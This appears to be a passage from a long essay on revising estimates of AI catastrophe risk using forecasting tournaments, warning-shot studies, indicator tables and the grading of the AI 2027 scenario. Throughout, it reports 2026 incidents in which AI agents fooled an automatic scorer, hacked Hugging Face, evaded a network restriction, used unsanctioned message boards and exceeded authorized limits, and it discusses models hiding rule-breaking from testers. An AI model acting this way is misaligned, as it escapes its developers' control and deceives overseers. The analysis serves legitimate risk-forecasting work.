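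Suppose a forecaster has confirmed Carlsmith's first two premises and gives alignment difficulty his 40%. She decides that incidents like these were 70% likely by the end of 2026 if alignment is that hard, and 35% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her probability for alignment difficulty rises to 57% and her p(doom) rises from 9.9% to 14.1%. The two incidents should count as one update, because they happened in the same month, in the same kind of test, and partly for the same reasons. Counting them separately would raise her p(doom) to 18%.

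The weakness of this calculation is that she is choosing the 35% after the event. Cotra's surprise is useful evidence here, because she works on these dangers professionally and still expected far fewer agents, less communication and a simpler motive. If even she would have given this incident a low probability, people who expected alignment to be easy should have given it a lower one.

Forecasters should also write indicators that include systems companies use or test internally. A question that counts only products on sale could easily miss the next incident of this kind. METR's data contain about nine times as many transcripts from an unreleased internal model as from GPT-5.6 Sol.

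### Whether a warning shot is bad news

People disagree about whether a warning shot should raise p(doom), and in the 2023 study the same group gave opposite answers a few weeks apart.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two disasters caused by AI before 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Participants answered once in about ten minutes and once with about an hour to think.

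| Median answer | Chance of both disasters | p(doom) if they happen | p(doom) if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23.3% |
| Concerned, one hour | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |
| Sceptics, ten minutes | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Sceptics, one hour | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

With more time, the concerned group's median after the disasters fell from 37% to 17%, below its median for a world without them. The sceptics' median rose to thirteen times their median for a world without disasters.

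The most likely reason for the concerned group's reversal is that an incident affects the estimate in two ways. It shows that AI is dangerous and poorly controlled, which raises the estimate, but it also frightens governments and companies, and the estimate should fall if they respond well. Concerned participants already believed in the danger, so the first effect told them little, while a good response could be a real improvement on what they expected. Sceptics had assumed both that AI would stay harmless and that society would deal with early problems, and two escalating disasters would contradict both assumptions.

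The change could also have more ordinary causes. In groups this small, a few revised answers can move the median a lot. The longer version also came with clarifications, for example that a drone attack wouldn't count if it could have happened without recent AI. And because the rule doesn't require any deaths, one participant may have imagined a plague and another a pair of expensive computer failures.

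The two effects are easier to handle separately. Suppose someone at 20% would go to 35% after a disaster that nobody responded to, and to 12% after one that prompted an effective response. If r is the chance of such a response, her estimate straight after the disaster should be

35% − 23% × r.

This equals 20% when r is about 65%. If she thinks an effective response is more likely than that, the disaster should lower her p(doom), however terrible it is. Someone who gives an effective response a 30% chance should instead go up to 28%, even if the two agree on everything about AI and disagree only about how politicians would respond.

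One sceptic in the study, under the pseudonym Blake, made much the same point. FRI's moderators asked him about an AI that is told to do something harmless, such as book a table for dinner, but starts gathering resources and resisting shutdown. He answered that a limited incident of this kind "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm". Proof of physical harm would worry him slightly more, and continuing or escalating harm would worry him more still.

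Cotra also argues against waiting for a bigger warning, because she doubts there will be another as clear as the one in July. The agents in July concentrated on fooling an automatic scorer, which made them careless about leaving evidence for people to find. Agents trying to fool human investigators could hide the evidence better, and companies could cover over the problem. If she is right, several years without an incident would be weak evidence of safety.

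### Has a developer shut down a power-seeking system?

One of the study's cruxes can be checked against the events of 2026. It asks whether, by 2030, an AI developer will try to disable or destroy a system of its own that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system has shown power-seeking behaviour. The developer may act voluntarily or because a regulator forces it to. Any of these counts as power-seeking, if the system does it autonomously:

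- obtaining a large amount of computing power;
- opening or taking over a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- trying to manipulate people into acting for it;
- getting into the controls of infrastructure or a factory;
- acquiring or interfering with weapons;
- copying itself, or evading its developers' or users' attempts to restrain it;
- hacking.

The pauses that made the news are mostly poor matches. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training. Both companies stopped activities, but their models remained in working order.

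The September incident is harder to judge. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that, on 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. Evading a restriction is on the list, and taking away a model's tools partly disables it. But OpenAI intended to resume, and most people wouldn't call a machine disabled because its owner had stopped using it until he could fit a better guard.

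OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Withholding a model from the public does not disable it, and a model can exceed its authorization without doing anything on the list.

The best match is in a footnote to METR's report and got much less attention. METR's investigators couldn't query the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them that after the incident "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

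| Event in 2026 | Behaviour on the list? | Did the developer disable the system? | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deactivates the internal model | Yes, hacking | Yes | Probably met |
| August training pauses | Yes, in the incidents before them | No | Not met |
| September stop and wider pause | Yes, evading a restriction | Partly, for a time | Doubtful |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Unclear | No | Not met |
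| AISI cuts off its own access to the most capable models | Yes | No, AISI didn't develop them | Not met |

The word "probably" is there mainly because the cost is uncertain. OpenAI hasn't published what the internal model cost, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. If the internal model was a large new system, it must have cost well over $10 million. If it was an existing model with some extra training, a judge could count only the cost of that training and say "no". A judge might also object that the agents had been told to hack something, although not Hugging Face, or that an encrypted model can be switched on again. This last objection seems weak, because the wording doesn't require permanence.

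A "yes" would surprise the sceptics, who gave it a median chance of 5% by 2030. The concerned group's median was 30%. But a "yes" wouldn't change anyone's estimate of p(doom) much. In their ten-minute forecasts, the sceptics' median p(doom) was 0.20% after a "yes" and 0.12% after a "no", while the concerned group's was 30% after a "yes" and 17.8% after a "no".

Even these changes may be too large for what actually happened. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who expect dangerous AI will imagine a question coming true in dangerous ways, while those who don't will imagine technicalities. A concerned participant may have imagined a system fighting off its makers. The crux also requires only that the shutdown come after the behaviour, not that the behaviour cause it. A forecaster who wants to use the crux until 2036 should require that causal link, specify how to count the cost of a modified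 model, and ask separately whether the system resisted.

### Society's response as an indicator

The shutdown crux is partly about AI and partly about the people in charge of it. Other cruxes in the 2023 study concerned only society's response. The table gives the concerned group's medians for events by 2030. The median in each column may come from a different person, so the figures in a row needn't average out exactly.

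| Response | Chance | p(doom) if it happens | p(doom) if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international agreements pause AI research for at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 10% | 25.8% |
| An international body including the US and China checks compliance with AI standards | 25% | 17% | 22.2% |
| The US adopts at least five of twelve listed AI policies | 36% | 18% | 27.8% |
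| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5% | 25% | 20.5% |

The concerned group would more than halve its estimate after an enforced pause, but would not change it after a testing requirement. This may be because a company can test a system and release it anyway. The sceptics' estimates stayed between 0.05% and 0.14% whatever happened to the first five. They thought AI was unlikely to become dangerous before 2100, with or without new rules.

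Public alarm is the exception, since it would raise the concerned group's estimate. Most participants seem to have considered what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. If AI suddenly topped the list of national worries, something bad would probably have happened first. Rosenberg and colleagues note that new regulation could raise an estimate for the same reason, even if the regulation itself helped. A forecaster can avoid confusing a response's effects with what it reveals by writing down how the response would change her estimate, given the incident that led to it.

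By this standard, most of the many responses in 2026 were weak. The company pauses lasted weeks, and no government enforced them. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an agreement at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) shows that the companies would police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't meet the testing crux. Four days earlier, the US had announced regular talks with China, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks could lead to the international body in the table, but that body would need a budget of at least $20 million and standards to check.

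Society's response can also weaken. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that in July the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Anyone who lowered their p(doom) when the EU passed those duties should have raised it a little after the postponement.

Independent investigation improves the evidence more directly than any other response. METR's access to OpenAI was unusually good, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to see more data. But OpenAI agreed to the visit voluntarily and helped set its scope. METR admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wants outside investigators to have the same powers as the US board that investigates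 plane crashes, and wants the law to grant those powers if companies won't.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry that would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. A forecaster could use this as an indicator by checking, after each serious incident, whether independent investigators published such an analysis within a year and whether the same kind of behaviour recurred.

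The second half of that question matters more, because it tests whether developers can repair failures outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that slipped past its network restriction did so on 20 September, about ten weeks after the attack, although OpenAI had spent much of the summer trying to prevent such breaches. Pessimists can point out that it happened despite that work, and optimists that it was far smaller than the attack and that OpenAI caught it. Optimists should be uncomfortable if such breaches are still happening in 2028.

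## Using forecasters' short-term records to judge their long-term estimates

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in 2036, but the people who make such forecasts also make shorter ones about test scores, energy prices and wars. We could check who did best on the questions that have already resolved and give their p(doom) more weight. This works only if whatever makes someone good at three-year questions also makes them good at judging whether AI will end civilization.

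### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed its 2022 tournament partly to test this assumption. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, some due within two or three years and others in 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarizes how the participants did.

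Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
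| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four came out high largely for one reason, that language models improved faster than most people expected. If we count them as one surprise of typical size, the ratio is just under 3 to 1.

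Suppose someone had trusted the two groups equally and averaged their median estimates of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, to get 1.7%. A ratio of 3 to 1 in the experts' favor would raise her average to about 2.3%. Trusting the experts completely would raise it only to 3%, their own median.

The climate questions weaken the case for the experts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have understood AI better, or people who work on a technology may tend to expect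 it to advance quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

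Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster's record on such questions mostly shows that they expect little to change, and p(doom) is about whether that expectation will one day fail disastrously.

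### What the missing correlation means

FRI then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest.

The superforecasters earned their reputation on earlier questions about world politics, and on these 38 questions they did no better than the experts who disagreed with them, so their low estimates shouldn't be cited as the verdict of people with better judgement. Worried people also can't claim that the most accurate participants agreed with them.

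Thirty-eight questions measure forecasting skill poorly, so the result does not show that skill is useless for judging p(doom). Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, says that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Luck makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. If luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and p(doom) would appear as only about 0.15. With 169 people, that is roughly the smallest correlation that counts as significant, so a study of this size would miss it about half the time, though it would probably detect a true correlation of 0.6.

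The participants were also similar in skill, so any link between skill and belief is harder to detect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement of the tournament noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange scenarios seriously, so their record might not be typical of their fields.

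Someone who dislikes the null result can easily find a few good forecasters who seem to contradict it. Another commenter listed forecasters with outstanding recent records, including the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus site, and noted that they gave higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that their own high estimate might have made the pattern easier to notice.

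#### The questions due in 2030

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, inside the ten-year window. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The result also depends on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

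Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, US spending on computer research, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of US output from software and information services. These are useful because they concern AI's effect on the economy, which benchmark scores can't measure. There are also questions about nuclear weapons, global temperature and deadly disease outbreaks.

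In 2030 FRI will be able to check whether the forecasters who were accurate over three years are still the accurate ones over eight, which is a more basic question than whether accuracy correlates with p(doom). If they aren't, there is little reason to expect their skill to extend to forecasts about 2100. If they are, FRI can look for the correlation again, using a combined record that has more questions and depends less on luck. FRI plans another comparison in 2050.

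### Forecasts that ran for decades

The dates of many earlier long-range forecasts have already passed, so studying them could provide evidence sooner than waiting for new ones. Luke Muehlhauser searched for such forecasts in 2019 and concluded in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that it was hard to learn much from what he found.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. A forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it's unclear whether a chess computer would count. Others were precise, but nobody had kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, so it's hard to tell a lucky guess from a well-founded prediction. There was also usually no simple rule to compare the forecasts with, so a good record might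 only mean that the forecaster had predicted easy things. Even in the best-known studies, the organizers apparently never went back to see who had been right.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely countries' borders were to change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

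| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average error (Brier score) | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average error (Brier score) | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

The specialists on nuclear proliferation clearly had some skill, since they beat even a rule that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, adds that their advantage over the generalists grew with the length of the forecast. Specialists on borders had no advantage, and errors in border forecasts grew with time about two and a half times as fast as errors in proliferation forecasts.

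This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. But the groups were small (13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and they spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the follow-up concedes that most of the questions may have been easy. The proliferation specialists had decades of cases to learn from, and could check whether a country had a weapons programme, hostile neighbours and allies to protect it. Judging whether AI will escape human control seems closer to the border questions, where specialists had no such well-established principles, and it may well be harder.

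#### The nuclear war question

The 1997 participants also gave probabilities for something much more like p(doom), the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The proliferation specialists gave an average chance of 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other participants gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in either period, so the specialists scored better.

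The specialists gave 29% for 50 years and 40% for 100, almost the same as the others' 30% and 42%, so their better record can't narrow the range for these longer periods. A better record could help us choose between the summit attendees and the sceptics in FRI's studies, who disagree enormously about 2100, but those two groups don't have enough scored forecasts in common.

The specialists' good record is also fragile, because one event would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. Under the logarithmic rule, where a lower score is better, the specialists would have scored 3.21 and the others 2.63.

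Until a catastrophe happens, the lowest estimate of its probability always scores best, whatever the true risk. Forecasters' short-term records are useful for judging their p(doom) only if they include many questions with surprising outcomes, such as the AI results in the 2022 tournament.

We can learn something immediately by checking whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent with each other. If the risk is 1% a year and each year is independent, the risk over 100 years is 63%, not 1% or 100%. The proliferation specialists came closer than the others to compounding risk this way, and they were also more accurate. It would be reasonable to ask people for their p(doom) over 10, 25 and 75 years on different days and compare the answers. The risk from AI may vary from year to year, so forecasters should be allowed to explain a mismatch, but many won't be able to.

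### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards careful thought about questions that nobody can resolve in time. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and wins more the closer she gets. If she believes the other team's members are capable and trying to work out the truth, her best strategy is to try to work it out too.

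In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the real outcome, a second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery.

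On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the people predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than those predicting reality. The superforecasters themselves did much better than all three groups on the main measure.

So reciprocal scoring can make people try about as hard as ordinary scoring does. But these questions resolved within four weeks and covered topics where good forecasters can learn from experience. We can't tell from this result whether superforecasters are worth imitating on AI in 2100.

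Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method could fail. Everybody might settle on an easy answer, such as zero, and win by agreeing on it. Friends on opposite teams might cheat. Someone with private information might ignore it because the other team is unlikely to have it. The researchers suggest remedies for all of these problems. One is to use large teams, so that someone on the other team is more likely to have the same information. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

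#### When everyone makes the same mistake

Larger teams don't help if everyone is wrong for the same reason. The mathematical model behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster receives a noisy signal of the truth, with independent errors that average out to zero. More effort makes each signal less noisy, so the group's answer gets closer to the truth. If the signals share a bias, more effort brings the group closer to the same wrong answer.

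Suppose the true risk is 10%, but the usual books and arguments lead careful forecasters to 1%. They will all say 1%, predict each other perfectly and collect their prizes. Now suppose one of them discovers the mistake. In the model, a forecaster cares both about being right and about matching the others, and she should report

**(a × her own estimate + b × the others' expected average) ÷ (a + b),**

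where a and b are how much she cares about each. If matching the others matters three times as much to her, she reports (10% + 3 × 1%) ÷ 4, or about 3%. The prize has made her hide most of what she learned.

The 2022 tournament shows that forecasters can make the same mistakes about AI. Someone who had given AI a 50% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 would have been far more accurate than the typical superforecaster, who gave it about 2%. But that person would have scored poorly in a contest to match the superforecasters' estimates.

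According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' views, gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. This could be because better forecasters worry less, or because participants with low estimates found the others easier to predict. Most participants gave low estimates, and people often assume that others think as they do. The second explanation is more plausible because accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, which doesn't depend on agreeing with anyone, showed no such pattern.

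A forecaster could still use reciprocal scoring in a ten-year test to get careful answers to questions that end after 2036. She should recruit the two teams from people with different backgrounds and beliefs about AI, to make shared errors less likely. She should also ask everyone for their own private estimate as well as their prediction of the other team's estimate. If someone's private estimate is 10% but they predict the other team will say 1%, their reasons are worth reading.

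### Marking a scenario before it ends

We can also check one detailed scenario as its dates arrive, instead of comparing many people. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI learns to do all of an AI company's coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, people slow down in time and align it.

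*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the first part of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. Their method is to write down a concrete path, measure how fast events move along it, and then lengthen or shorten the rest of the timeline to match. They found that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. OpenAI's yearly revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but the scenario predicted that companies would reach that valuation in June. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

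Some of the grades depend on choices made after the fact. The 65% comes from averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median gives 84%, mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was close to schedule. The category average seems the fairer choice, but the scenario's writers could have committed to it in 2025. METR's 80% time horizon for coding progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the writers' model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they originally published, which contained an error. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a poor mark for how much AI speeds up research mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting point, rather than slow progress since.

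At 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Grading the forecast partway through is useful here because it turns "AI 2027 was too fast" into new dates that people can check.

But even the pace is hard to extrapolate. The scenario is fast because it assumes that progress will accelerate, and an accelerating path looks much like a steady one at first. In their model's typical path, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. At the growth rate that the UK AI Security Institute estimated, it would be only around 11 hours by then. Unless newer models have broken that trend, this measure, which was on schedule in February, will be far behind by the end of the year. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the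 end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

#### Why the pace doesn't confirm the ending

*AI 2027* shows the limit of this method. It has two endings, one in which nearly everyone dies and one in which they don't, and both share the same history until late 2027. If every prediction up to that point came true, the scenario would deserve great credit, but the correct predictions would support both endings equally.

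In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that a more specific story is less likely to be true, though he thinks it is still worth working through. As with Carlsmith's premises, confirming the early steps makes the whole story more likely but can leave the later steps as doubtful as before.

Correct forecasts of benchmarks are some evidence about a person's expected dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores for 2025. But people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch notes that this is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, whose founders criticized Yudkowsky and Soares. Both could predict next year's benchmarks perfectly and still disagree just as much about when AI will transform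 the world and whether it will kill us.

The scenario's predictions about alignment are more directly relevant to its ending, but they are the hardest to grade. It predicted that by late 2025 AI models would deceive researchers in a few contrived demonstrations, while incidents in ordinary use would be less extreme than those of 2023 and 2024. The graders call Grok's "MechaHitler" episode a possible counterexample, but they couldn't decide how far it counted, because users had provoked some of the behaviour and the scenario had excluded such cases.

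The fictional company in *AI 2027* also tells the government that its model is "aligned". Investigators can gather evidence on such a claim long before a disaster by looking for unauthorized actions, as METR and the UK AI Security Institute did in 2026. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading was therefore too pessimistic in objecting that nobody can grade the claim until something goes properly wrong. A scenario writer could predict how many such incidents investigators will confirm each year, how serious they will be, and how often the same fault will return after a developer says it has fixed it. The two endings of *AI 2027* would need different numbers for these predictions, so that grading them part-way through could help to tell the endings apart.

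## Combining the evidence into one revised estimate

A forecaster can judge every indicator correctly and still combine the answers badly. Her best protection is to make most of the decisions before any answers arrive:

1. Write down the starting estimate, with its event, its end date and the share of the risk that falls inside the ten years.
2. List five or six indicators from different steps of the scenario, with a rule, a deadline and two probabilities for each. One probability is for a dangerous world and the other for a safe one.
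3. Fix the review dates, say every second October, and keep to them even if nothing seems to have happened.
4. At each review, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio for every new answer, including the answer "it didn't happen".
5. Keep every version, with a dated reason for each change.

Anything that happened before the start date belongs in the starting estimate. If someone set her estimate in October 2026 with the July attack on Hugging Face in mind, she can't count that attack again in 2028.

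### Two people, two futures

All numbers in this example are invented. Ana, from the earlier examples, starts at 20%, and Nora, a sceptic, starts at 1%. Both put a quarter of their risk before October 2036, so a decade without a catastrophe multiplies their odds by 0.75. They agree on all the probabilities below. In the "dangerous world", AI causes an existential catastrophe between October 2036 and 2100. In the "safe world", it doesn't cause one before 2100.

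| Indicator (illustrative numbers) | Type | Dangerous world | Safe world | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030, AI agents can finish half of a fixed set of projects that each take a skilled person a year | Capability | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| In 2032, outside testers catch leading models hiding broken rules in over 1 in 1,000 realistic tasks | Behaviour | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
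| By October 2036, an AI system causes $1 billion of losses by taking resources nobody allowed it to take: *if the testers' answer was yes* | Behaviour | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| The same incident: *if the testers' answer was no* | Behaviour | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |
| At the end of 2034, US law still lets companies release their most capable systems without independent approval | Response | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
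| In 2035, inspectors find that a leading developer can't shut down every copy of its best system within a day | Response | 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 0.71 |

The incident has two rows because models that break rules in tests and hide it are more likely to cause trouble outside the tests. For simplicity, Ana and Nora treat the other answers as unrelated within each world.

In the alarming future, the answer to every question is yes. In the reassuring future, the agents still finish their year-long projects, but every other answer is no. Both futures include highly capable AI, since otherwise Ana might be reassured only because powerful AI was late.

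| Evidence by October 2036 (illustrative) | Nora, alarming | Ana, alarming | Nora, reassuring | Ana, reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| No catastrophe | 0.75% | 15.8% | 0.75% | 15.8% |
| Year-long projects | 0.94% | 19.0% | 0.94% | 19.0% |
| Testers' findings | 1.9% | 31.9% | 0.54% | 11.8% |
| Billion-dollar incident | 3.6% | 48.4% | 0.42% | 9.4% |
| Release law | 5.4% | 58.4% | 0.28% | 6.5% |
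| Shutdown inspection | 8.7% | 70.1% | 0.20% | 4.7% |

The uneventful decade can come first because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. A review in 2030 would remove only the risk that had already passed.

Both futures are extreme. Ana's own figures imply about a 1.4% chance of the alarming sequence and about 13% for the reassuring one. Most other possible sequences are mixed. For example, if the agents finish their projects and the testers catch models hiding broken rules, but there is no billion-dollar incident, no law and no failed inspection, Ana ends at 25% and Nora at 1.3%. Neither estimate would have changed much after ten years of careful work, which will probably feel like a failure but can be the correct result.

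#### Whether they converge

In the alarming future, the gap between Ana's and Nora's estimates grows from 19 percentage points to 61. In the reassuring future it shrinks to less than 5, but Ana's estimate is still more than 20 times Nora's. Ana's odds start at about 25 times Nora's, and that multiple stays the same whatever the evidence, as long as they both use the same likelihood ratios.

Ana's and Nora's odds can converge only if they disagree about how surprising the evidence is. Suppose Nora is so confident in current safety methods that, even after the testers' findings, she gives the incident only a 5% chance in the safe world. Her ratio for the incident is then 10 instead of 2, and her estimate in the alarming future ends at 32%. Ana's odds are then only five times hers. A sceptic who says that real harm would change her mind should have a number like that 5% in her table. If she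 would have put 25% there, the harm would change her mind less than she thinks.

The evidence from real disagreements isn't encouraging. The replication crux was one of the best that Rosenberg and colleagues found for bringing sceptics' and concerned experts' estimates closer together, but they expected its answer to narrow a typical pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

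In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Many of them understood the problem better afterwards without giving up their theory. Ana and Nora might do the same, for instance by discovering that they disagree about the law rather than the models.

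### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each ratio measures what an answer adds to the answers already counted. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 10% and they have two indicators, each with a ratio of 3. If the indicators are independent within each world, the odds go from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%.

Suppose both indicators are reports, from different testers, that the same model deceives its users. Each report alone has a 60% chance in the dangerous world and a 20% chance in the safe one. But once the first report is out, the second has a 90% chance in the dangerous world and a 75% chance in the safe one, because the testers are studying the same model. The second report therefore has a ratio of only 1.2, and the odds go to 3.6:9, a probability of 28.6%. Treating the reports as independent would overstate the probability by more than 21 percentage points.

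Ana would make a smaller version of this mistake if she ignored the testers' findings when judging the incident. The incident has a ratio of about 2.9 on its own. Using that instead of 2 would leave Ana's estimate at 77% instead of 70% at the end of the alarming future, and Nora's at 12%.

The error can also make AI look too safe, for instance if she counts ten passed tests as ten independent pieces of evidence for safety when the model may have recognized that all ten were tests.

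Dependence between two indicators can also make the second one stronger evidence. A serious incident might be only mildly alarming, and so might a government passing no AI law in a year without one. But if a government passes no law even after a serious incident, that could be much more alarming than multiplying the two separate likelihood ratios would suggest.

A forecaster can check whether two indicators are dependent by assuming she knows the first answer and asking, in each world, how much the second would surprise her. If it would hardly surprise her in either world, its ratio should be close to 1. She can't write down every combination of five or six indicators, but she can run this check on the two or three pairs most likely to share a cause.

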